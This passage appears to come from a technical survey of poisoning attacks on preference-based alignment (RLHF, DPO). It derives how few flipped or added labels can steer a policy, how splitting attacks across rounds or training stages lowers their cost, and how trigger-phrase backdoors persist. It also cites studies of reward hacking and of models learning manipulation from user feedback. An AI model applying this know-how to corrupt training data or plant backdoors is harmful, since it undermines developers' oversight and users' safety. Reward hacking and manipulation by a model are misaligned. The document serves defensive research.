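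Suppose the policy implicitly gives a comparison's recorded label probability $p$. The comparison then pushes the weights toward the preferred response with a strength proportional to $\beta(1-p)$. Flipping the label reverses the push and makes its strength proportional to $\beta p$. The two strengths add up to $\beta$, so the flip changes the gradient by $\beta\,\Delta\psi$ whatever the current policy is, where $\Delta\psi$ is the difference between the two responses' features.

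This turns the attack into a selection problem. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target policy. Training ends at the target if the chosen flips shift the gradient by exactly $-g^\dagger$. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so one flip contributes at most $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. An attacker who accepts a leftover gradient of size $\varepsilon$ can replace $\|g^\dagger\|$ with $\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon$.

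With $\beta$ in the denominator, a smaller $\beta$ might look safer. But $g^\dagger$ also depends on $\beta$, because every clean comparison's contribution to it is proportional to $\beta$ and also depends on the reward gap that the target policy implies. The one-prompt example shows the combined effect. If the two responses' features differ by the maximum of 2, the bound is exact, apart from rounding:

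$$F = n\left(\sigma(\beta \log 99) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \frac{\lambda \log 99}{4\beta}.$$

The first term is the number of flips needed to overcome the honest labels, and the second is the number needed to overcome the ridge term. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives these values:

| $\beta$ | To overcome honest labels | To overcome the ridge term | Total flips |
|---|---|---|---|
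| 1 | 490 | 1 | 491 |
| 0.1 | 113 | 11 | 124 |
| 0.03 | 34 | 38 | 73 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 115 | 126 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.03 reduces the number of label flips the attack needs by a factor of almost seven. Below 0.03, the number rises again, but only because the ridge term then outweighs the labels, which reduces the influence of uncorrupted labels as well.

The curvature of the loss explains why weaker flips can do more damage. Near the reference, the curvature in this example is $\lambda + n\beta^2$, so one flip moves the weights by about $2\beta/(\lambda + n\beta^2)$. That is 0.002 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.018 at $\beta = 0.1$. The gradient from each flip is a tenth as large at $\beta = 0.1$, but the loss is so much flatter that the weights move nine times as far.

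#### Which labels to flip

The number of flips also depends on how well the available comparisons line up with the attacker's target. Finding the smallest successful set is NP-hard in general, and some targets are out of reach for any set of flips. Yang and colleagues prove that no attack with $K$ flips can succeed exactly if

$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big),$$

where $B$ is the largest shift that any one flip can cause and $\mu$ measures how closely the directions of any two shifts can align, from 0 to 1. Suppose $g^\dagger$ is ten times as long as $B$. If some flips point the same way ($\mu = 1$), the condition rules out attacks with fewer than 10 flips. At $\mu = 0.1$ it rules out fewer than 28, and at $\mu = 0$ fewer than 100. Diverse comparisons therefore offer some protection, whereas near-duplicates help the attacker.

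In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) look for the fewest label flips that produce a given reward function. Their reward model is linear in fixed features, so the labels affect it only through a weighted sum of feature differences, and two sets of flips with the same sum have the same effect. For example, 10 flips with a feature difference of 1 in some direction can replace 100 flips with a difference of 0.1 in that direction. They turn this substitution into a convex optimization problem that can reduce the number of flips in any existing label-flipping attack. The reduction is largest when the model has few features relative to the number of comparisons, because more sets of flips are then interchangeable.

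In such a model, the 10 replacement flips don't have to be on the harmful topic, so a developer who audited only labels on that topic could miss them. The theory idealizes the attack by letting the attacker adjust the probability of each label continuously, when a real label is either flipped or not.

Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from a small frozen language model. In one test, they chose 7 of 50 comparisons to flip, computed the resulting target and ran two algorithms to find the flips. Both recovered all seven, and the faster one took about a ten-thousandth of a second. The policy retrained on the recovered flips was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. Because the target came from a known set of flips, the test shows that the search works but not how many flips an attacker would need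 to reach a harmful target of their own choosing.

In neural networks, the gradient shift from a flipped label depends on the current weights, so it is no longer constant. A set of flips that cancels the gradient at the target therefore guarantees only that the target is a stationary point, and training may end elsewhere. In RLHF with a linear reward model, a flip shifts the reward model's gradient by a constant that doesn't depend on $\beta$. The KL penalty enters only in the next stage, when it determines how far the policy moves in response to the changed reward.

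### Adding comparisons

Nika and colleagues study a well-informed attacker who adds comparisons instead of flipping labels. For any response, this attacker can find a second response whose features differ from the first by any chosen vector. The policies are again log-linear.

For RLHF with a KL penalty and $\bar n$ clean comparisons, their Theorem 4.2 shows that an attack can succeed with a number of comparisons on the order of

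$$\frac{\beta^2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \varepsilon'\big)^2}{s^2\,\|\Gamma\|^2} + \frac{\bar n}{s^4}.$$

This is the form for single responses, where $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy and $\varepsilon'$ is the tolerance. The quantity $s$ is small when the clean comparisons contain little information about some direction in feature space, and $\Gamma$ is the average difference in features between responses from the target and from the learned policy. The first term grows with $\beta^2$ and with the square of the divergence between the target and the reference. But $\Gamma$ also depends on the target and shrinks as the learned policy gets closer to it, so the relationship is not purely quadratic. The appendix proof ends with $\bar n^2$ in the second term instead of $\bar n$.

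Theorem 4.2 gives only an upper bound on the number of comparisons an attacker needs. A developer would want a lower bound, showing that fewer would not be enough, but Nika and colleagues prove none for RLHF.

The role of $\beta$ is clearer when there are no clean data. For the target to be optimal, the reward must equal $\beta$ times the log ratio of the target to the reference, so the reward weights must be proportional to $\beta$. The bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to the squared length of those weights, and therefore to $\beta^2$.

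For DPO without clean data, Theorem 5.3 gives upper and lower bounds of the same form, although they require different tolerances:

$$\hat n = 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\| - \sqrt{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2 \right\rceil, \qquad \xi = \max_x \frac{x}{1+e^x} \approx 0.278.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The number of comparisons grows with the squared distance between the target and reference weights, and $\beta$ doesn't appear in the formula. If $\lambda = 1$, the distance is 10 and we ignore the tolerance, the attacker needs 360 comparisons.

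With the same features and the same $\lambda$, the RLHF bound is also 360 at $\beta = 1$ but only 4 at $\beta = 0.1$. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO stays closer to the reference under attack than RLHF when the target is far away. In this example, however, the difference comes from the ridge terms. Defining $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ turns the DPO loss into the reward model's loss with a ridge weight of $\lambda/\beta^2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's effective ridge weight is therefore 100 times RLHF's, and giving RLHF the same weight would raise its bound to 360.

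Without a ridge term or clean data, a single added comparison would cause unlimited drift at the exact optimum, as with the unanimous labels on triggered prompts described earlier.

Clean data should make the attack harder, but the known bounds don't establish by how much. The lower bound for DPO with clean data, Theorem 5.2, is the formula above minus $\bar n$. In the example it becomes $360 - \bar n$, which is uninformative once the dataset contains 360 clean comparisons. The corresponding upper bound, Theorem 5.1, grows in proportion to $\bar n \beta + \lambda$. For a dataset of 20,000 comparisons, the number of corrupted labels needed could therefore fall anywhere in a very wide range.

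### Spreading the attack over rounds

A cost that grows with the square of the distance favors small steps. If moving a distance $D$ from the reference costs $cD^2$, and each round's policy becomes the next reference, then $T$ equal steps cost

$$T \cdot c\left(\frac{D}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{cD^2}{T}.$$

Theorem 5.3 covers a single round, but applying it to each round in turn shows how much splitting the drift across rounds reduces the number of comparisons needed. Drifting a distance of 10 takes 360 comparisons in one round, but only 40 in ten rounds of distance 1, at 4 per round. This derivation assumes no clean data and a ridge term that moves with the reference.

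The number of corrupted labels needed grows quadratically with drift for two reasons. The ridge term pulls the weights back toward the reference with a force proportional to their distance from it. The added comparisons also push the weights less as that distance grows, because DPO's loss flattens. Resetting the reference undoes both effects.

The saving in labels is smaller at a low $\beta$. For a step of distance 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, the attack that needs the fewest corrupted labels would use feature differences of about 8, but the features in this model can't differ by more than 2. The following totals include this limit.

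| Number of rounds | Added comparisons, $\beta = 1$ | Added comparisons, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 360 |
| 2 | 180 | 188 |
| 5 | 80 | 130 |
| 10 | 40 | 120 |

However many rounds the attacker uses, they need at least $\lambda D/\beta$ corrupted comparisons in total, which is 10 at $\beta = 1$ and 100 at $\beta = 0.1$.

#### The effect of fresh clean data

Suppose every round also includes 1,000 honest comparisons whose features differ by 2 along the attacker's direction and whose labels are evenly split. At $\beta = 1$, the attacker needs to add about 36,300 comparisons to cover the distance of 10 in one round, or about 27,400 in total over ten rounds. Spreading the attack over ten rounds reduces the number of added comparisons by about a quarter, compared with 89% without the honest data.

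The saving in corrupted labels shrinks because each honest comparison can pull the policy back only up to a limit, however far the policy has moved. A single large step meets that maximum resistance once, while ten smaller steps meet substantial new resistance in every round. The case without clean data is still realistic when the attack uses a secret trigger phrase.

An attacker who can only flip labels gains even less. A flip shifts the gradient by the same amount however far the policy has moved. In the one-prompt example without a ridge term, raising the harmful response's probability from 1% to 50% at $\beta = 1$ takes 490 flips in one round. Spread evenly over ten rounds of 1,000 comparisons each, the same move takes 1,129 flips in total. Kusaka and colleagues prove a lower bound that also suggests no benefit from spreading the attack out. The bound is proportional to the change in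 the labels, so splitting that change evenly over ten rounds leaves the total the same.

The attack is still harder to detect, as noted earlier, because the attacker flips only 11% of the labels in each round instead of 49%. Fresh data might also help the attacker in a way the one-prompt example doesn't capture. In a varied dataset, an attacker who needs many flips in one round soon runs out of the most influential comparisons, while ten datasets provide ten sets of them.

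The choice of reference and the handling of old labels matter more than spreading the flips across rounds. The table gives the number of flips needed for the harmful response to reach 50% after round ten, again with $\beta = 1$, 1,000 new comparisons per round, and evenly split honest labels.

| Pipeline | All flips in one round | Equal flips in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, newest labels | 490, in round ten | 4,900 |
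| Fixed reference, all labels so far | impossible | 4,900 |
| Moving reference, newest labels | 490, in any round | 1,129 |
| Moving reference, all labels so far | 357, in round one | 1,129 |

With a fixed reference and pooled labels, even if an attacker flipped every honest label against the harmful response in one round, only 55% of the pool would favor that response. With a moving reference and pooled labels, the attack that needs the fewest flips of these comes early, because training counts those flips again in every later round. The reduction in flips is larger at low $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, 39 flips in round one are enough, compared with 113 for an attack that must succeed in a single round.

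The attacker must corrupt more labels if honest labelers disfavor the harmful response. With an honest reward gap of 0.5 against that response, an attacker facing a moving reference has to flip about 12% of the labels in every round just to keep the response's probability from falling.

### Attacks on learners that keep collecting feedback

In online RLHF, the learner chooses what to do next based on the feedback so far, which can reduce the number of labels a persistent attacker has to corrupt. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues attack a learner that estimates rewards from comparisons with one baseline trajectory (a sequence of states and actions). The attacker leaves the labels alone when the learner follows the target policy, and otherwise replaces them with labels that would be typical if the learner's behavior had earned no reward.

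The learner soon favors the target policy and rarely tries anything else, so the attacker has little left to corrupt. Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of corrupted labels needed before the learner settles near the target. The limit depends on the complexity of the possible reward functions and on the required accuracy. In their simulation, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid earns the most by moving right and the least by moving down. Under attack, it learned to move down everywhere, and the number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of trajectories.

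The learner has no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a reference policy. A penalty toward a fixed reference might keep some probability on other behavior, which would give honest labelers more behavior to correct and the attacker more labels to corrupt.

They also propose a defense that collects many comparisons of each trajectory and raises low scores slightly in case an attacker has pushed them down. Under attack, the defended agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same rate as an ordinary agent that was not attacked. But the attacker in this test was very weak. The stated parameters imply that it flipped fewer than one in a million of the roughly 8 trillion simulated comparisons for each trajectory the learner queried.

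#### What a limit on flips guarantees

A more demanding test allows the attacker $C$ flips in total, to use whenever they like. Ni and Lai design a learner for this case and bound its regret, meaning the total performance it loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. They focus on the worst outcomes, but when the goal is ordinary average reward and the environment's dynamics are known, the main terms of their bound are

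$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{K} + \frac{dC}{\kappa},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of reward features, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into preference probabilities. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning. The second is the cost of corruption, and it grows with the number of flips but, apart from logarithmic factors, not with the number of episodes. If $C$ grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

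The learner gives less weight to comparisons that involve features it has little data on, where a false label could do the most damage. It sets each weight before receiving the label, which limits the influence of any single flipped label even if the attacker adapts to what has happened so far.

The guarantee depends on $\kappa$ and requires a known upper bound on $C$. If reward gaps never exceed 1, $1/\kappa$ is about 5. If they reach 4.6, the gap at which labelers agree 99% of the time, $1/\kappa$ is about 101 and the corruption term is roughly 20 times as large.

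In simulations with 6,000 episodes and 20 flips, the weighting cut average regret to about 2,650, from about 5,400 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either, but its estimates became unreliable as the flips increased. With 80 flips and known dynamics, its confidence set excluded the true reward in all ten trials, while the two robust learners' sets always contained it.

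Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, show that some harm from corrupted labels is unavoidable. Their learner receives labels from $M$ sources, and each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the correct ones by a total of at most $\omega$ over $K$ episodes. Their algorithm's regret is on the order of $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general, except by constant or logarithmic factors.

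They also construct a case in which a learner that treats all labels as correct and pools them has regret on the order of $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With $K = 10,000$ episodes and $\omega = 50$, this is 5,000, while the corruption term for their algorithm is 50, leaving out the same factors. More sources reduce the first term of the bound but not the second, because the model allows every source to deviate in the same direction. The bound therefore doesn't show how successful a few malicious labelers would be among many honest ones.

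These guarantees come from using the whole history of comparisons to estimate rewards while limiting the influence of suspect labels, not from a KL penalty. A training loop that resets its reference to the latest policy and discards old labels lacks this protection. The "fixed reference" in Ni and Lai's work is a single trajectory that serves as the other side of every comparison, and in Shi and colleagues' work it is a policy that generates trajectories for comparison. Neither learner is penalized for moving away from its reference.

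A limit on regret is also different from a limit on drift. Honest labelers may rate a harmful and a harmless response equally if they miss a hidden flaw, such as a subtle vulnerability in code. An attacker can then move the policy from the harmless response to the harmful one without causing any regret. The single-round cap on drift still applies, because it doesn't depend on what honest labelers prefer.

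## What experiments on repeated rounds show

The formulas for a moving reference assume exact optimization and treat each prompt separately, but real training does neither. The most direct test of how much this matters would run the same adaptive attacker against a fixed reference in some runs and a moving one in others, but apparently nobody has done this yet. The closest studies use random label flips, feedback that always favors the newest model, honest labels with a very weak penalty, or poison in successive stages of training.

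### Random flips with a moving reference

Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds of DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, with each round's policy becoming the reference for the next round. The first round used 12,000 human-labeled comparisons about helpfulness. In later rounds, the current policy wrote new responses to the training prompts, and the reward model UltraRM-13B ranked them. Fu and Xue flipped each label with the same probability in every round. To measure progress, they had GPT-4.1-nano compare each model's responses with those of the SFT model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

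| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

If the labeler always prefers the better response before labels are flipped, the reward gap in favor of that response is 2.2 at a 10% flip rate, 0.85 at 30%, zero at 50% and −0.85 at 70%. These gaps add up when the reference moves, so the formulas predict steady improvement at 10% and 30%, little change at 50% and steady decline at 70%. The 50% and 70% runs fit this prediction. But at 10% and 30%, the model improved for two rounds and then got worse, even though most labels were correct.

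Chance may explain part of the reversal. If each win rate comes from one comparison on each of the 1,000 test prompts, its standard error is about 1.6 points. The third-round drops are 1.8 points at the 10% flip rate and 2.2 points at 30%. The decline at 10% is probably real, though, because other measures fell too. UltraRM's average score went from 0.621 to 0.589, and the win rate on prompts from a different dataset went from 57.4% to 51.1%.

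Comparing the 30% and 70% runs helps separate the effect of the labels' direction from other damage. Flipping 70% of the labels exactly reverses the reward gap that remains after flipping 30%. If accumulation alone explained the results, the two win rates would move away from 50% by similar amounts in opposite directions. The distance between them grows every round, from 3.8 points to 8.7 and then 10.4, but their midpoint stays at about 51% for two rounds and then drops to 48%. Something other than the labels' direction made both models worse in the third round.

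DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and a moving reference does not restore the lost probability. This could explain at most part of the decline, because the run without flips kept improving and the run with 50% flips lost only 1.1 points in the third round.

Honest feedback also added less each round, while the flips continued at the same rate. Without flips, the three rounds gained 8.2, 3.8 and 1.9 points. Random errors shrink relative to the signal only if honest feedback keeps adding to it. In the third round, the 10% and 30% runs fell about 4 points short of the clean run's gain, so both lost points. It is unclear why 10% flips reduced the gain nearly as much as 30% in that round.

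Fu and Xue attribute the decline to noise that passes from round to round through the reference. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not test the same flips with a fixed reference. With 10% of labels flipped, using a merged average of past policies as the reference raised the third-round win rate to 68.4%, so the choice of reference seems to matter. But rDPO, a variant that corrects DPO's loss for random flips, reached 65.9%, which suggests that some of the damage comes from how DPO handles wrong labels.

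The damage grew with every round in the 70% run, which is the most relevant one for attackers. They are unlikely to corrupt most of a large dataset, but a few hundred labels may be a majority of those on a narrow topic.

### Always preferring the newest model

Roe and colleagues studied feedback that is biased in the same direction in every round, as an attacker's would be. They used 100 preference pairs to seed Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a trait such as superstitious optimism about luck. In each later round, the latest model wrote the preferred responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. Each round had 40 to 160 pairs in the main experiments, and $\beta$ ranged from 0.025 to 0.4.

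GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for trait strength and for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

When each cycle continued from the last model, the luck trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle. A mystical, effusive tone that Roe and colleagues call "bliss" also grew strongly. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment, which they seeded with examples of risky financial advice, hardly grew. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, neither luck nor misanthropy grew significantly. They then tried harder to produce growth in the restarted version, using a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle. The luck score rose somewhat but stopped rising after the second cycle.

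Amplification reduced quality somewhat. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences in one example were much shorter by the fourth cycle. Coherence dropped sharply in three of the luck runs, one with 120 pairs per cycle at $\beta = 0.025$ and two with 160 pairs at $\beta = 0.025$ and 0.05. A developer would easily notice those failures. Roe and colleagues worry more about the other runs, in which a model became more biased while still appearing to work.

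All three breakdowns occurred at low values of $\beta$ and with the larger datasets, as the formulas would suggest. Roe and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so the factor of $\beta$ in DPO's gradient probably mostly cancels. A lower $\beta$ then lets the policy move further before DPO's loss flattens. Without this scaling, a lower $\beta$ would also have made the updates smaller, which could have hidden the pattern in such short runs.

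Continuing and restarting seem to differ as predicted for a moving and a fixed reference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because restarting changed both the initialization and the reference. The labels were also unanimous, so the exact optimum would be extreme in both versions. The restarted models stayed moderate at least partly because training was short. Each restarted cycle made only 80 updates from the same starting point, using 160 pairs once, two per update.

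Inheriting weights from the previous round does not seem to be enough on its own to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues also trained the same model repeatedly on documents it had written, continuing from the last weights each time but without preference labels, and found no significant amplification. DPO differs from this training because it pushes the model away from one response as well as toward another. The luck trait grew even when the rejected responses came from a recent model instead of the initial one, so a small difference between successive models may be enough to keep it growing.

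Only the most extreme of these runs resemble the collapse onto a single response described in Chen and colleagues' theorem. Roe and colleagues estimated how many plausible next tokens (words or parts of words) the model had at each step. In the luck runs, this number initially rose along with the trait, and it fell sharply only in the three runs that lost coherence. A check for loss of variety could therefore miss a growing trait for several cycles.

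### Honest labels with a very weak penalty

Wolf and colleagues ran four iterations of RLHF, using eight random seeds for most settings. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons in place of people, and nobody corrupted its labels. The reward models trained on these labels still made errors, and a policy that exploits such errors raises its training reward without getting better. Wolf and colleagues measured this overoptimization by scoring the policies with the 7-billion-parameter model.

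Training the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses reduced overoptimization. In the first iteration, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the SFT model got negative scores from the large model. In the final iteration, scores stayed positive even at those distances. Training the reward model on all comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample. Most methods improved little after the third iteration, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

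Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling data and restarting from the SFT model. That setup kept the reference fixed, as did the earlier calculations in which pooling diluted a single poisoned round.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice tested. Policies that continued from the last iteration started each iteration further from the SFT model and didn't recover from early overoptimization. Their average score from the large model never rose above zero in the third and fourth iterations, while restarted policies with data sampled in the same way improved every time. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

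The KL penalty probably contributed little to this difference. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the penalty for moving 200 nats from the reference is 0.02 units of reward, compared with 20 units at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference changed along with the initialization here as well, but with such a weak penalty the initialization is the more likely cause. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a fixed reference works when $\beta$ is large enough to restrain the policy.

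The failure to recover is worse than the formulas predict. At the exact optimum, every response keeps some probability, so enough honest feedback can reverse earlier drift. Wolf and colleagues point to falling entropy as an explanation, meaning that a heavily optimized policy produces less varied responses. Labelers then see few alternatives to the bad behavior, and training has little good behavior to reinforce. An attacker who narrowed the policy early might therefore make honest feedback less effective even after the attack stopped.

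Repeated training can also go wrong when user feedback is imperfect but not malicious. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies a loop in which a developer repeatedly collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the latest model and trains on them. It uses KTO, which learns from ratings of single responses instead of pairs. The paper attributes the resulting manipulation to imperfect feedback, not to KTO, and predicts that other methods would produce it too.

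### Poisoning successive stages

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a targeted attack over several rounds. The researchers poisoned the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and then the preference data for Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the SFT data, they added a trigger phrase to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, they added the phrase to some prompts and flipped the labels. The poisoned SFT model served as the reference for direct preference optimization (DPO).

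The table gives results for Qwen3 1.7B. Attack success is the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that the final model answered harmfully.

| SFT refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the SFT data gave the reference a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but poisoning the SFT data alone failed after DPO on clean preference data. The preference data did not contain the trigger, so DPO would have left the backdoor in place if training treated each prompt separately. Instead, training on ordinary harmlessness comparisons also changed the responses to triggered prompts. A corrupted reference can therefore be less dangerous than the one-prompt formulas suggest,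 provided that the honest feedback opposes the same kind of harm.

But clean training had suppressed the backdoor without fully removing it. Splitting the poison between the two stages worked better than putting all 1.5% into the preference data. It also took fewer corrupted examples, because the refusal dataset is smaller than the preference dataset. Poisoning 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples means changing about 23 of them. If the preference set had about 42,500 pairs, as the public version does, the split attack corrupted roughly 450 examples in total, while the preference-only attack corrupted roughly 640.

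The odds formula offers an explanation. Suppose that clean training would leave a harmful response at 0.01% in an unpoisoned model and at 1% in a model with a suppressed backdoor. Both figures look safe in a small test. If poisoned preferences then multiply the odds by 100, the harmful response reaches 1% in the first model and 50% in the second. (These numbers are invented, and Sanderson and colleagues did not measure the odds.)

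With PPO, poisoning only the SFT data or only 5% of the reward model's training data had almost no effect. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but failed completely on Qwen3 1.7B. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that security tests of a single training stage underestimate the risk to the whole pipeline.

They also ran a longer sequence on Llama 3 8B, with SFT followed by DPO and then PPO, using the DPO model as the reference for PPO. This comes closest to two rounds of preference training with a moving reference. When the SFT and PPO data were poisoned but the DPO data were clean, the backdoor largely disappeared during DPO, and the later poison did not restore it. When the DPO data were also poisoned, or were poisoned instead of the SFT data, the backdoor persisted through PPO. Unlike in the earlier one-prompt example, the honest labels here opposed the harmful response.

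Sanderson and colleagues chose the poisoned examples at random and set the amount for each stage in advance, so their attacker didn't respond to what earlier training had done. They also used the poisoned model as the reference throughout and ran no comparison with a clean one. The results therefore show that poison can combine across stages, but not how much of this effect a fixed, clean reference would have prevented.

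### Changing the reference alone

Studies of reward hacking and mathematical reasoning come closer to separating the effect of the reference from that of the initialization, although none of them involves an attacker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed reference with one periodically reset to the current policy. Training continued from the current weights in both cases. The experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and also tried resets with DPO. The models summarized online posts, and a separate, larger reward model judged how often each model's summary beat a reference summary.

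| Model | GRPO, fixed | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

The trained reward model stayed fixed throughout each run, so its errors always pushed the policy in the same direction. Ackermann and colleagues also show that, at the exact optimum, resetting the reference is equivalent to lowering $\beta$, which implies that resets should make those errors easier to exploit. Yet with GRPO, resets led to much better summaries in three of the four models. On Pythia 1B, they also tried lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference, but none of the values they tried matched the results of resetting.

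Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the path training takes. After each reset, the gradient grows and then shrinks as the policy settles into a region where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. They found that the reward model was more accurate in such regions. The exact-optimum formulas leave out this effect, so they can predict the wrong result even when only the reference changes.

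This result suggests that a moving reference does not always amplify reward errors, but it may not extend to poisoning. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a preference for flat regions could backfire if the reward model is wrong across a whole flat region. An attacker who consistently rewards some behavior across many prompts might create that kind of error. The advantage of resets was also less consistent on a second dataset of general instructions, where resets scored between 3.6 points below and 0.5 points above an ordinary KL penalty.

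*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that continued training from an already trained checkpoint while still penalizing divergence from the original model, a combination that Roe and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues did not test. At $\beta = 0.001$, the policy's divergence from the original model quickly fell toward zero, and its score on a mathematics competition largely stopped improving. The penalty was strong enough to undo changes already present in the starting weights. If changes caused by poisoning behave the same way, continuing from a poisoned checkpoint would not necessarily make them permanent.

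The Skywork team responded by removing the penalty from every training stage for its released models. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a related problem, in which the KL term came to dominate the loss during long training and updates shrank. Its solution was to periodically reset the reference to a recent version of the policy and restart the optimizer.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) likewise reports better results on mathematics problems like those in training when the reference was updated each round. It notes that strong regularization toward the original model helps preserve performance on other tasks. Developers thus have practical reasons to give up a fixed reference, and an experiment on poisoning would need to measure how much keeping one reduces performance.

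### The missing experiment

Experiments with poisoned preferences have mostly used data collected before training. In their October 2026 paper on defenses against label flips, Yang and colleagues cite seven experimental studies of this kind but only one attack on a learner that keeps collecting feedback, the attack on online RLHF described earlier. That learner had no KL penalty. The studies of repeated training are limited in a different way, because they use only random, uniformly biased or honest feedback. They also use small models, with 410 million to 4 billion parameters in the three main studies.

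An experiment that varied the initialization and the reference independently would show which of the two causes drift to accumulate. The table shows how drift should change over the rounds under a repeated attack in each case.

| Initialization | Reference | If the reference is responsible | If the initialization is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | fixed | stays level | stays level |
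| last round's policy | fixed | stays level | grows |
| original model | moving | grows | stays level |
| last round's policy | moving | grows | grows |

Roe and colleagues tested only the first and last rows, where the two explanations make the same prediction. The second row matters most in practice, because a developer can save computation by continuing from the last policy while keeping the original reference. If drift stays level in that row, a fixed reference caps cumulative drift even when training is imperfect. If drift grows, early stopping lets the effects of poisoning build up in the weights despite the penalty. Running each combination for several training lengths would show whether any growth disappears as training approaches the optimum.

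Every combination would face the same attacker with the same total number of label flips. In some runs, the attacker would spread the flips evenly over ten rounds. In others, it would see samples from the current policy before each round and decide how many of the remaining flips to use and where. The best timing should depend on the pipeline, as it did in the earlier calculations. Adding an attacker who can only upvote the model's own responses, like the user in the study by Hillel and colleagues, would realistically test whether early success makes later attacks easier.

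To measure drift, experimenters would need to pair each attacked run with a clean run that uses the same prompts and random seed. After every round, they should record the log probabilities of a fixed set of harmful and harmless responses, on prompts with and without the trigger. Counting harmful responses would not be enough, because Sanderson and colleagues measured zero attack success in models where a backdoor could still make later poisoning more effective. The clean runs would also show how much ordinary improvement a fixed reference prevents.

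An academic group could run this experiment. It would test the four combinations with no attacker, a steady attacker and an adaptive attacker, using either pooled data or only the newest data, with five seeds for each setup. That makes 120 runs, or 1,200 trained models at ten rounds per run. For comparison, Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000 models for their study. If the formulas are even roughly right, the effect should be easy to see after ten rounds.

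## Reference-update rules that keep a cumulative bound

Besides keeping the original reference forever or replacing it after every round, a developer can replace it less often, average it with older policies, or penalize divergence from two policies at once. The formulas for the exact optimum show how long one corrupted round keeps affecting the policy under each rule, and how much honest feedback can achieve. Most of these alternatives slow the growth of drift but don't bound it.

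### Slower updates

Suppose the developer replaces the reference every five rounds and trains only on the newest labels. The effect of a corrupted round then disappears after the next clean one, unless the corrupted round comes just before a replacement. In that case, its whole shift passes into the reference and stays there. An attacker who knows the schedule can therefore cause as much permanent drift by corrupting only the round just before each replacement as by corrupting every round.

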